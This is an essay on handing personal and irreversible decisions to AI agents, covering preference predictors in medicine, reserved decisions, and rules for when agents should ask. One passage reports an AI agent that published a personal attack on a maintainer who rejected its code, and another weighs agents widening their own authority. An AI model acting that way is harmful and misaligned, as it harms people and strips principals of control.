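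Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. In nine of those, they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading its reasons, so their original choices matched the agent's in only 56 cases, about 75 per cent. A rule that accepted CPR in the first two scenarios, where the outlook was better, and refused it in the other three would have matched 53.

| Who or what predicted | Correct | Simple rule | Correct |
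|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, on a clot-dissolving drug | 96% | Everybody wants it | 97.5% |
| Surrogates, on life-saving treatment | 78.4% | Treat if there is a 1% chance of regaining reason, memory and communication | 78.5% |
| Starke and colleagues' best model, on CPR | 70.6% | Everybody wants it | About 63% |
| ACPAgent, on CPR | 75% | Yes in the first two scenarios, no in the rest | 71% |

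The simple rules use no information about the individual, and only the two AI systems did better than the rule. ACPAgent's lead is three cases, which is far too few to mean much.

The nine changes of mind may matter more than the score. ACPAgent may have helped people decide what they wanted. One woman said that she didn't know how to speak for herself and that the agent gave her the words. It may also have talked people out of a sound first answer, and the study can't show which happened. Another participant felt that the agent had been training her, rather than the other way round.

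Participants disagreed about how much power such an agent should have. One would have trusted it over doctors and over her relatives, who might want her to live "no matter what". Another agreed with most of its recommendations but thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to it. Sim and colleagues favour an intermediate role, in which the agent argues for the patient's recorded wishes but does not replace human oversight. In Singapore, even a human proxy's instructions about resuscitation don't bind doctors, who must consider the patient's best interests.

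### Whether a prediction can stand in for consent

Even if a model could predict with 99 per cent accuracy that a conscious patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon would still have to ask, because consent means that she has given permission. If the surgeon relied on the prediction instead, the patient would have no chance to ask questions, request a different anaesthetic or change her mind on the way to the operating theatre.

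Supporters of predictors can accept this, because they want to use predictors only for patients who can no longer consent. A surrogate's decision isn't the patient's consent either, but permission from someone the law has authorised to decide. A prediction can help the surrogate get the decision right, but accuracy alone doesn't give anyone authority. If S's neighbour could guess her wishes better than her husband could, the neighbour would be a useful witness but would have no authority to decide for her.

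Some critics object to how software predicts a patient's wishes. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that treatment should reflect the patient's own values, which demographic correlations may miss. A personalised predictor partly meets this objection, but other critics reply that software cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues respond that nobody demands this of relatives. If a man has told his wife that he would refuse dialysis, she can report it without knowing why. This is a good response where the patient left a clear statement, but a weaker one where the model has inferred a wish from thousands of unrelated messages, because the family has nothing definite to check.

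Values can also change with illness. People may think they could not bear to live with paralysis and then adapt to it. Even within one session of the Singapore study, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference they had given ACPAgent. Earp and colleagues reply that advance directives go out of date too, and that a predictor could include data from the patient's last weeks before losing capacity. This helps with gradual change but doesn't help much with someone who has had dementia for years and seems content, because her old emails reflect what she thought about dementia before she had it. Earp and colleagues accept that such a patient's present attitudes may deserve weight in their own right.

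Hospitals may have reasons to prefer one treatment decision over another. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences, but participants worried that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minorities. The training data could cause such a bias unintentionally. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records reflect the institution's perspective and often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients.

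Relatives have conflicts of interest as well, since they may inherit the patient's money or have to pay for the care. Running the model on a local computer, as Earp and colleagues suggest, would protect the patient's privacy, but it would not stop a hospital from choosing a model that suited its budget. An overall accuracy score would not reveal this bias, because a model that was wrong about 30 patients in 100 would get the same score whether its errors were evenly split between unwanted treatment and wrongly denied treatment or were nearly all denials. Testers should therefore count the two kinds of error separately. They could also borrow the design of *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), which gives language models the same clinical case with different statements of the patient's values and compares the recommendations.

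### Advising a surrogate or replacing one

Shalowitz and colleagues noted in 2007 that hospitals could use a predictor to advise or replace the surrogate, or could let people choose between the two in an advance directive. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to advise and humans to be responsible for the decision. The surrogates in the 2022 interviews also wanted to control how doctors used it.

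At current accuracy, the case for replacing a human surrogate with a model is weak even if accuracy is all that matters. Suppose S's husband is right 68 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no decision, a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Replacing him would gain two percentage points. If doctors consulted both, the answers would match in about 57 per cent of cases, and matching answers would be right 83 per cent of the time. When the answers differed, the model would be right only 52 per cent of the time, so the doctors would know that the case was doubtful and that they should look for more evidence. In practice, some mistakes would overlap, because both may misjudge an unusual patient, and matching answers would then be weaker evidence.

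The benefit also depends on the husband giving his view before he sees the prediction. If he reads the prediction first and adopts it, their agreement adds no information, and the model has in effect replaced him, although his name is on the form. Critics fear that families will find a numerical prediction hard to resist, or feel they must disprove it. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to use the predictor, but this protects only those who decline before they see the result.

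Relying on a prediction alone is more tempting when a patient has no trusted proxy, as was true of six of the 15 people in the Singapore study. For them, a prediction might be a doctor's only evidence of the patient's own wishes, so it would be worth considering. But a prediction from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time would still be too uncertain to settle a case like Cruzan's under Missouri's standard.

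An AI system can do more for patients before they lose the capacity to decide. Some may never need a surrogate if they have enough help. Kerr and Gruben describe supported decision-making, in which friends and family explain the options to someone with reduced capacity, who still makes the decision. Software could help with the explaining. Earp and colleagues discuss having software that predicts a patient's preferences draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. The patient could then correct the guesses and sign the document, which would make the choices their own.

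## Reasons for and against reserving a decision

Relatives misjudge what patients want about a third of the time, and the models that predict votes still make many mistakes. If mistakes were the only reason to keep a decision personal, that reason would weaken as models improved. One way to find other reasons is to imagine an agent that never makes a mistake.

Nadia has an AI agent that always predicts correctly what she would choose if she had all the facts and thought carefully. This week she has to vote in an election, answer a marriage proposal from her partner, make a will and decide whether to have a knee operation. She tells the agent to handle all four without asking her. No real agent is this good, but the example shows which arguments for reserving a decision depend on the agent making mistakes.

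### The knowledge argument

1. Whoever makes a personal decision should know what the person prefers.
2. On personal matters, nobody else can know this.
3. Therefore, nobody else should make the decision.

The Georgia judge who refused to let Mary Worthy's father seek a divorce for her reasoned this way. Boni-Saenz points out that courts may have either of two problems in mind. Some preferences are idiosyncratic, like a taste for bitter drinks. Others stay hidden because people act on them in private, or too rarely for anyone to see a pattern, as with divorce.

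He replies that both problems show only that a surrogate may fail at substituted judgment. A surrogate who can't tell what someone wanted can still decide based on what would be best for them, as courts do for children. That works for a person in a coma, but it doesn't justify guessing at Nadia's interests, because anyone unsure what she wants can ask her.

If Nadia's agent is perfect, the second premise is false and the argument fails. A weaker version remains, because she can't know that the agent is perfect. To check a prediction, she has to think the question through herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She can check hundreds of its predictions about restaurants, but she may marry only once, so she has little chance to test its predictions about marriage.

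### How close real agents come

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of telling an agent what one wants. They asked 267 American adults to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, such as a certain prize or an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a participant's past choices, and another received only the instructions. Participants' cash bonuses usually depended on a choice that one of the agents had made.

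Finally, the participants made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents.

| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 past choices | 73% |
| The 13 past choices | 74% |
| A standard economic formula fitted to the 13 past choices | 75% |

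Past choices were a better guide than instructions, and two well-chosen ones were enough to match the instructions. But even the agent with all 13 choices did only slightly better than the agent that knew nothing about the participant, getting about 9.5 of the 13 questions right compared with about 8.5.

The participants' main difficulty was putting their preferences into words, which was hardest for those whose choices departed from the standard theory of risk. For example, many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Under the theory, dividing both chances by four should not change their preference. Each additional inconsistency of this kind lowered the score of the agent given instructions by 4.1 percentage points and the score of the agent given past choices by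 2.6.

These reversals also make it less clear what Nadia's agent would have to predict, because after careful thought some people would call their reversal a mistake and others would stand by it. Ellis and Huang scored their agents against what people chose on the day, which is easier to observe than a considered choice but may differ from it.

A newer model might not do much better with the same information, since the economic formula did about as well with it as Claude did. An agent with years of its user's emails and purchases would have far more information. However, the new lotteries in the experiment closely resembled the old ones, whereas most people have no series of past marriages or wills for an agent to learn from.

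Participants were also poor at telling which agent served them better. Excluding those whose two agents were equally accurate, 56 per cent chose the more accurate one, not significantly better than chance. The model also mattered. When instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it ran on Claude, but only 49 per cent if it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

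### The constitution argument

1. Making a vow or a hard choice means committing oneself.
2. Nobody can commit another person, even if they know what that person would do.
3. Therefore, if someone else decides, the person has not made the vow or the choice.

If Nadia's agent correctly predicts that she would say yes to Tom's proposal and accepts it for her, Tom learns what she would say, but she hasn't said it. In the same way, a correct forecast that a man will apologise is not an apology. This argument for reserving the decision holds even if the agent never makes errors.

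The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) explains why this may apply to choices as well as vows. A choice can be hard, in Chang's sense, even for someone who knows all the facts. A student might know that a career in law would bring more security and one in philosophy more intellectual excitement, and find neither better overall. The careers aren't equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par".

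In these cases, Chang argues, people can create a new reason by committing themselves to something that one option offers. If the student commits herself to intellectual excitement, she may have most reason to choose philosophy, and she has partly made herself into the person she is. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the right answer, and people making hard choices to authors writing their own life stories. Kozlovski concludes that people who leave hard choices to AI damage their own agency.

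Chang's theory does not support a ban, though. Chang accepts that people may rationally drift into an option, for instance because it is safe or will please their parents. Letting an agent choose could be another way of drifting. *Human in the Loop!*, also by Chang, rejects a rule that machines may only ever advise, partly because algorithms already choose people's news and decide who qualifies for a mortgage. It proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and ask for human input. For a personal agent, that would be an approval step that depends on how the options compare rather than on how much they cost.

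An agent that recognizes hard choices may be difficult to build. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to find the best option cannot identify hard choices. Many combine their goals into a single score, so one of any two options must score higher or the two must tie. Other systems list every option that no alternative beats on all counts, but even an easy choice can leave several options on that list. Preventing a genocide and having a piece of cake could both be on it, because the cake better satisfies a desire for cake. Wang thinks language models need separate treatment because they can at least describe a choice as hard. Even Nadia's agent might predict what she would pick without detecting that she would struggle over it.

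Hardness is also a poor guide to which decisions the law should reserve. Chang thinks that choosing a hairstyle or a toaster can be hard in this sense, whereas leaving everything to an only child may be easy. Wang replies that some hard choices matter less than others, and that it is fine to pick a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona at random. Chang disagrees about picking at random, but Wang's view is more practical for anyone who wants an agent to book flights. Kozlovski denies that high stakes are the test, because people already let software trade stocks and drive cars. Neither hardness nor high stakes alone seems enough to justify reserving a decision. Marriage usually involves both, along with a promise to another person.

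### The inalienability argument

John Stuart Mill thought that the law should generally leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves. But in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. The reason for respecting the man's choices is his freedom, and this choice would end it. Applied to delegation, the argument runs:

1. Others should respect an adult's choices because freedom to choose is valuable.
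2. Some transfers of authority give up that freedom itself.
3. Therefore, respect for freedom is no reason to uphold those transfers.

The agent's accuracy makes no difference to Mill's argument. A slave whose owner always gave the orders the slave would have chosen would still be a slave, because the owner could give different orders at any time. But the argument is far from justifying a ban on delegating any personal decision. Nadia has handed over four decisions, and she can take them back until the agent acts. Mill's argument would apply if she gave the agent permanent control over her life.

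In *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik writes that people cannot give away their autonomy, but that those who lack or have lost the relevant abilities may still come under a guardian. Boni-Saenz quotes this passage in support of surrogates. Kuflik's point also means that the ban on giving up autonomy applies mainly to people like Nadia, who still have those abilities.

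Margaret Radin, a legal scholar concerned with markets, argues that treating personal attributes as interchangeable goods threatens personhood because it detaches something integral from people. Lawyers make similar arguments against selling organs. Boni-Saenz considers how this reasoning might extend to delegation: if the law let others make people's most intimate decisions, people might lose the private sphere in which they form their identities and relationships.

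Radin admits that no formula can identify which things are personal in the relevant way, so each case needs a moral judgement. That makes the argument hard to turn into a list of reserved decisions. It also has little force against Nadia, who isn't selling anything. The argument would have more force if the company behind her agent offered a discount to users who let their agents vote for them.

### The responsibility argument

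1. Someone must be able to justify a serious decision and answer for it.
2. Software can do neither.
3. Therefore, software should not make serious decisions.

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that machines should not make evaluations, because they lack the moral agency to do so and cannot provide the considerations that would justify an evaluation. He also argues that no one can measure how good a machine's evaluations are, and that machines that evaluate would be in a position to change people's values.

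In an earlier talk, *What Machines Shouldn't Do* (2023), Robbins concluded that machines should only describe. On this view, Nadia's agent could tell her how many patients walk without pain after knee surgery, but not that she should have the surgery.

Nadia's agent avoids some of these objections because it predicts what she would choose, not what she should choose. What she would choose is a fact about her, and she could test the prediction. The objection about values is harder to answer. If Nadia stops thinking about politics because her agent votes for her, she may gradually lose the views it is supposed to predict.

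*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) separates original decisions from derivative ones and argues that only moral agents should make the original ones, because people need to be able to hold decision-makers accountable. An incident described in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) shows how accountability can break down. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a personal attack on him on its blog. The person responsible for the agent later got in touch, but only anonymously.

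In that case, somebody was responsible but hard to identify. Everyone knows that Nadia's agent is hers, and she could accept responsibility for its decisions in advance, but she might struggle to explain them. Tom could reasonably expect her to tell him why she wants to marry him, and a list of predicted reasons would be a poor substitute.

But people don't have to explain most reserved decisions. The secret ballot exists so that nobody can hold voters to account, and a capable patient can refuse surgery for any reason. The responsibility argument therefore applies better to officials who decide about others, such as judges. Cox (2026), in an article on automating judicial decisions, disputes it even there, arguing that human judges don't provide the kind of explanation demanded of machines, so the need for explanations doesn't count in favour of human judges.

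### The pressure argument

1. If people can waive a reservation, others can make the waiver a condition of something they need.
2. People with the least bargaining power are the least able to refuse.
3. Therefore, a reservation that people can waive will fail many of those who most need it.

Suppose a health insurer charges less if customers let their AI agents consent to treatment, because waiting for patients to decide costs money. A wealthy customer can pay extra to keep the decision, but a cleaner with two children would probably take the discount, and a perfect agent would predict that choice.

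If the cleaner's agent is also perfect, though, she will get exactly the treatment she would have chosen. She still loses the chance to decide for herself, but the pressure argument doesn't establish how much that is worth. It explains why people shouldn't be able to waive a valuable protection, but a separate argument is needed for why the protection is valuable. Its value is easier to establish with real agents, because the cleaner would also suffer from their mistakes.

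Voting is different, because pressure can change the choice itself. Someone who needs money might decide, after careful thought, to sell her vote for $200. A perfect agent would then cast it as the buyer wants, but the secret ballot would let her take the money and vote as she likes.

Under American law, some consumer rights already cannot be waived, such as bank customers' protection against unauthorised transfers. The drawback of such rules is that they also bind people who would have waived the right freely. They also don't stop every kind of pressure, since a son can still stand over his father while the father writes a will by hand.

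### Boni-Saenz's case for delegation

Boni-Saenz makes the most developed argument on the other side, starting from the capabilities approach, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice. On this theory, a just society gives everyone real opportunities to do and be certain things, such as living in good health, forming relationships and owning property. Personal decisions are the ones through which people use these opportunities. They include deciding whether to marry, but not whether to eat from a plate or a bowl.

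Boni-Saenz argues that personal decisions are like religious and political liberties, which are adequate only if everyone has them equally. Housing, by contrast, can be adequate for everyone without being equal. People who have lost capacity can make personal decisions only with someone else's help. He compares a surrogate to a wheelchair. A person who travels in a wheelchair is still travelling, and in his view a person who makes a decision through a surrogate is still exercising the capability to decide. The comparison works best when the person can still express some preference. It is more strained when they can't, because the surrogate then has to choose for them, whereas a wheelchair doesn't choose where its user goes.

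His reply to the courts does not depend on that comparison. Barring a surrogate doesn't leave the decision unmade, he argues, but hands it to the law's default:

| Decision | What happens if no surrogate may make it |
|---|---|
| Marriage | The person stays single |
| Divorce | The marriage continues |
| Will, if there isn't one already | Inheritance law divides the estate |
| Vote | The person does not vote |
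| Treatment | The person goes untreated, or existing treatment continues |

Boni-Saenz argues that if people are harmed when someone else makes their decision, they are harmed at least as much when a general rule determines the outcome. Legislators write inheritance rules for the average family, while a daughter deciding for her father may have known him for fifty years. Calling the decision personal also hides the rule's effects. He links this to a feminist criticism of the law, that treating family life as private has allowed domestic violence to continue.

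He accepts that a ban on delegation might be justified if a large majority would want the default, circumstances rarely changed and surrogates often abused their power. He thinks courts should be suspicious of a guardian who wants to marry someone off, since few people would want that, but he would make an exception for a person who has an accident on the way to their wedding and whose partner still wants to marry them. He would require guardians with a conflict of interest to get a judge's approval in advance, except for end-of-life care, which doctors already oversee.

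His argument concerns only people who have lost capacity, and in a footnote he sets aside the question of whether people who still have it should be able to delegate. Under his proposal, an agent's power over personal decisions would begin only once the principal could no longer make them.

Barring Nadia's agent leaves the decision with her, so the main premise does not hold in her case unless she never gets round to deciding. Many healthy adults die without a will, and the default then applies to them just as it does to someone with dementia.

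### Adults who want guidance

Nadia could reply that it is her life and she is entitled to be guided. Adults may follow a priest, a parent or a doctor without question. She could ask her agent how to vote and do exactly as it recommends, and no election official would object. A rule that stops the agent from voting for her therefore makes her go to the polling station, but it can't make her think for herself.

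Reserving a decision for the user may be worthwhile because it gives her a last chance to notice that she disagrees with her agent. Reading one consent form takes minutes, but having to approve every purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Her objection to this requirement is strongest when the decision mainly affects her and she can reverse it. It is weakest for voting, because waiving the secret ballot for herself would make it easier to put pressure on other voters.

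The freedom to choose an AI adviser helps a person only if she can choose a good one, and participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment did little better than chance at this. But people also choose human advisers badly, and the law mostly allows them to.

### Whether the better decider should decide

A more radical objection is that whoever would decide best should decide. Kozlovski observes that if one job is ideal for someone, it would be absurd to ignore that just because the decision is personal. On this view, even Nadia's agent is not good enough, because it accurately predicts what she would choose rather than what would be best for her. If she would choose the knee operation after careful thought but be worse off with it, an agent designed only to promote her welfare would refuse it on her behalf.

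Kozlovski replies that a hard choice has no single right answer, so no decider can be better at finding one. Cox makes the related point that uncertainty about which values are correct weakens the claim that machines would make better decisions than judges. Neither reply works for easy questions. If one painkiller is safer than another and just as effective, it is the better choice whether a person or a machine identifies it.

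But an agent that can identify the better painkiller can recommend it to Nadia. That gives her most of the benefit and leaves the decision with her. Taking the decision away would help only if she would otherwise ignore good advice, which capable patients are free to do.

### Votes, marriages, wills and treatment

The table shows how much force each argument keeps if the agent is perfect and Nadia can withdraw its authority until it acts.

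| Argument | Vote | Marriage | Will | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | None | None | None |
| Constitution | Weak | Strong | Strong if the choice is hard | Strong if the choice is hard |
| Inalienability | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Responsibility | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Pressure | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

If every voter had a perfect agent, an election would show what the public would choose after careful thought, which might well be better than what elections show now. The strongest reason to reserve the vote is therefore to protect people from bribes and threats. Another reason is that the losing side would have to trust that millions of agents had predicted correctly, and nobody could check this without asking people how they would have voted.

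The strongest reason for reserving the decision to marry is that when Tom proposes to Nadia, he is asking for her commitment, which her agent can't supply however well it knows her. Reserving the decision also does little harm, because she stays single until she answers and can take as long as Tom is willing to wait.

The case for reserving will-making is weaker. If Nadia dies on Wednesday without a will, inheritance law will divide her estate by a formula, even though her agent could have said exactly what she wanted. One solution would be to use the agent's prediction as a personal default that applies only if she leaves no will. Boni-Saenz mentions personalised default rules but notes that they are at an early stage and may suit personal decisions less well than financial ones. Relatives would also have a reason to tamper with the agent's data, and Nadia, the only person who could correct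 the prediction, would be dead.

If an accident has left Nadia unconscious and the surgeon can't wait to operate on her knee, a perfect prediction of her choice is the best possible evidence of her wishes, and ignoring it would serve no purpose. If she is awake, the surgeon still has to ask her, because even a perfect prediction isn't consent.

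## Irreversible commitments and the grant of authority itself

None of the statutory lists bars an agent from selling a home, settling a lawsuit, resigning from a job or publishing a secret on the principal's behalf. Large gifts come closest to being barred, because an American agent usually needs an express grant of authority to make one. Under professional rules, American lawyers must leave the decision to settle to the client, though the client can tell them in advance which offers to accept.

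An AI agent should leave these decisions to its principal mainly because they are hard to undo. A mistake in any of them can hurt someone for much longer than a wrongly cast vote can.

### The cost of going back

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that every act is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. A more useful measure is the cost of restoring the earlier position, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Undoing the purchase of a sweater costs the return postage, while undoing the sale of a house may cost tens of thousands of dollars. No sum will make people forget a secret they have read. A permanent loss can still be minor, as when someone has a wisdom tooth removed.

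The difficulty of reversing a commitment can change from day to day. An employer may let someone withdraw a resignation on Monday but refuse on Friday, after offering the job to somebody else.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose Paul has an offer of $400,000 for his house. He has an even chance of getting a job in another city, will hear next month, and will want to sell only if he gets it. If he sold now and then had to stay, replacing the house would cost him $460,000, including fees and the move. Selling now therefore carries an even chance of losing $60,000, an expected loss of $30,000. Waiting carries an even chance of having to accept a price $10,000 lower, an expected loss of $5,000. Waiting is worth $25,000 to him, and he would lose that value if an agent accepted today's offer.

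The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. As Sunstein explains, they thought that the expected benefits of logging had to be adjusted for the options it would destroy. Fisher later wrote that this matters when the future is uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. Paul's case meets all three conditions, though he would gain nothing by delaying if he had no news to wait for.

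Waiting can be irreversible too. Suppose an insurer offers to settle Paul's injury claim for $80,000, but only until noon on Friday, when he will be on a plane. If his agent waits, he may lose the offer, and if the agent accepts, he gives up his right to take the claim to court. The agent should try to keep both choices open, such as by asking the insurer for more time. It would be even better to ask Paul for his lowest acceptable figure before he boards.

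### When to ask

Under a simple rule, an agent asks its principal when *p* × *L* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong about what the principal wants, *L* is the part of the resulting loss that nobody could recover, and *c* is the loss from asking. Acting without asking loses *p* × *L* on average. Asking loses *c* but, if the principal answers correctly, prevents the loss of *L*.

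The figures below are illustrative. In the last column, Paul has heard about the job, and his agent is 99 per cent sure he would accept the offer for his house.

| | $40 sweater, returnable | $40 sweater, no returns | House sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Unrecoverable loss | $6 postage | $40 | $60,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.30 | $2 | $600 |
| Cost of asking | $1 | $1 | $50 |
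| Should the agent ask? | No | Yes | Yes |

If two sweaters cost the same but Paul can return only one of them, his agent should ask him only before buying the one he can't return. A spending limit wouldn't distinguish between these purchases because it is based only on price.

For the house, asking is worthwhile if the agent would be wrong more than once in 1,200 such sales ($50 divided by $60,000). Agents are probably far less accurate than that. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, even agents that had seen a person's past choices mispredicted about a quarter of the new ones.

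Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a more general version of the rule. Their agent simulates the possible answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average, and asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But in one test that set the user's effort per question very high, it did worse than an agent that asked nothing.

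The agent has to estimate *p* itself, which is a weakness. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was reasonably accurate when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely, which could be dangerous in medicine.

An agent that follows the simple rule will also risk a very large loss if it estimates that the chance is small enough. If Paul's agent estimated the chance of a mistake about the house at one in 2,000, the expected loss would be $30, and it would sell without asking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a separate cap on the probability of severe harm. If the cap for losses above $50,000 were one in 10,000, the agent would have to hold back, however low the expected loss.

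Asking doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because people misread questions and press the wrong button. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a model in which a fairly patient person gives the wrong answer one time in ten. In that model, the agent's best policy is to ask for confirmation once before it acts. If the errors are independent, both answers will be wrong only one time in a hundred. Confirmation helps much less if the person has misunderstood the question, since they will probably misunderstand it again.

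The burden of a question also depends on what else the person has to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or get on with other work. A question about sweaters may delay one about a house, so no ranking that scores each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues credit Eric Horvitz with arguing in 1999 that software should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting a user before it does so.

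### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts one person's loss at a time, so it undervalues checking when many agents make the same mistake. Suppose a million people let agents built on one model settle small claims against an airline, and the model accepts offers that are on average $40 too low. Checking an offer properly would take $50 worth of each person's time, so no agent asks its user to check, and together they lose $40 million. One person who checked and publicised the mistake could save everybody else money, but no agent counts that benefit when deciding whether to ask. The company that makes the model is better placed to do the checking, for example by having experts review a sample of settlements.

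Some losses are also hard to express in money. Suppose Paul's agent writes to his relatives to explain why he missed a wedding, and mentions that he was in treatment for alcoholism. Sunstein argues that goods such as a friendship or a species have finite value but differ in kind from money, so a single scale misdescribes them. People still pay to avoid risks to such goods, so the agent could enter a figure for *L*, but it would be guessing what Paul's privacy means to him. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. It would be safer for the agent to skip the estimate and ask Paul before it discloses anything about his health. If the secret were his sister's, her loss would count too, and Paul's permission might not be enough.

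The rule also fails for decisions that people reserve for themselves because it matters who makes them. Nadia's perfect agent is never wrong about what she would choose, so *p* is zero and it never asks her, whatever is at stake. It would accept Tom's marriage proposal on her behalf. The case for reserving that decision is that marriage requires her own commitment, which the formula leaves out.

### Small steps that add up

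An agent can also make an irreversible decision through steps that each look reversible. Suppose Paul tells his agent to get things ready in case he moves. Over six weeks it gives his lodger notice, gives up his daughter's school place, sells the second car and takes nine similar steps. Each would cost Paul about $2,000 to reverse. If the agent is 98 per cent sure that he will move, the expected loss from each step is $40, which is less than the $50 cost of asking him, so it never asks.

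The agent should have asked Paul whether he had decided to move before it took the first step. All twelve steps depended on that decision, so one $50 question could have replaced twelve separate ones, which would have cost $600 to prevent an expected loss of $480. By the time the agent asked him to approve the sale of the house, the lodger had left and the school had given the place to another child. Paul could still refuse, but staying had become so expensive that he might feel he had to sell.

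*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes this pattern in AI agents more generally. An agent makes an unverified assumption early and builds on it, and an early action that it can't undo limits later corrections. To prevent this, an agent could keep a running total of what it would take to return to the starting point and ask the user when the total passes a limit.

Research on when to involve people covers only part of the problem. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often users should confirm an agent's work during a long task, but it accounts only for time and leaves irreversible harm to future work. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for agents that work with human oversight, uses a model to judge whether a proposed action is irreversible or would take complex steps to undo. The model also receives the task's history, which it would need to detect a series like Paul's.

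### Authority over the agent's own authority

A person raising an agent's spending limit should judge the change by what the agent could do before they notice a problem. If Paul lets his agent spend $5,000 a day and checks his account once a month, he could lose about $150,000. Raising the limit can still seem safe to him, because no money leaves his account when he does it and he can lower the limit again whenever he likes.

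Appointing an agent and widening its authority are decisions a person may need to reserve, even though both are easy to reverse. An agent that could widen its own authority could also remove the requirement to ask before selling the house, and every other restriction would last only as long as the agent left it in place. Even someone who wanted to delegate everything else would have a reason to keep these decisions.

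Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent's actual authority must come from what the principal said or did, as the agent reasonably understood it. Even apparent authority must be traceable to the principal, so an agent can't create it just by claiming to have it. An agent may appoint a subagent only if authorized to do so. These rules don't apply directly to an AI agent if it is legally a tool, but the reasoning does, because an AI agent that could recruit other agents at will and give them powers it lacked would have no effective limits.

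Paul doesn't have to approve every small adjustment. He could let the agent raise its grocery budget by up to 5 per cent a year to keep pace with prices, because he has then set the limit himself.

Giving up the power to revoke an agent's authority is more serious, because it removes the means of correcting all the other mistakes. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can normally end an agent's authority at any time by telling the agent, even if they had agreed otherwise. The principal may owe compensation for breaking the agreement, but the agent still has to stop. In Swiss law, Article 34 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911) lets a principal restrict or revoke authority at any time and voids any advance waiver of that right.

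American law usually lets a principal revoke an agent's authority, with exceptions mainly for powers that protect someone other than the principal. For example, a borrower can give a lender an irrevocable power to sell pledged property if the borrower defaults. Shareholders can also make some voting proxies irrevocable. An AI agent has no loan to protect, so it fits neither exception. The company that runs the agent might qualify, for example if it lent the user money, but that would justify a power only over the collateral.

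### Binding one's future self

People can have good reasons to limit their own power to overrule others. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and drowning, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, a person similarly arranges for others to override the person's later wishes.

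The closest real example is the self-binding directive in psychiatry, which lets a patient agree in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient draws it up with the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask doctors to admit her when she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, even if she insists she is well. The Netherlands has regulated these directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people have completed one and that doctors rarely rely on them to treat somebody.

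Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people in Britain who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. About 77 per cent supported self-binding directives. Of the 463 supporters whose reasons the researchers analysed, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 opponents, half worried about how directives would work in practice, and 40 per cent thought that their wishes when unwell were still valid. Only about 6 per cent of those who received the survey completed it, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

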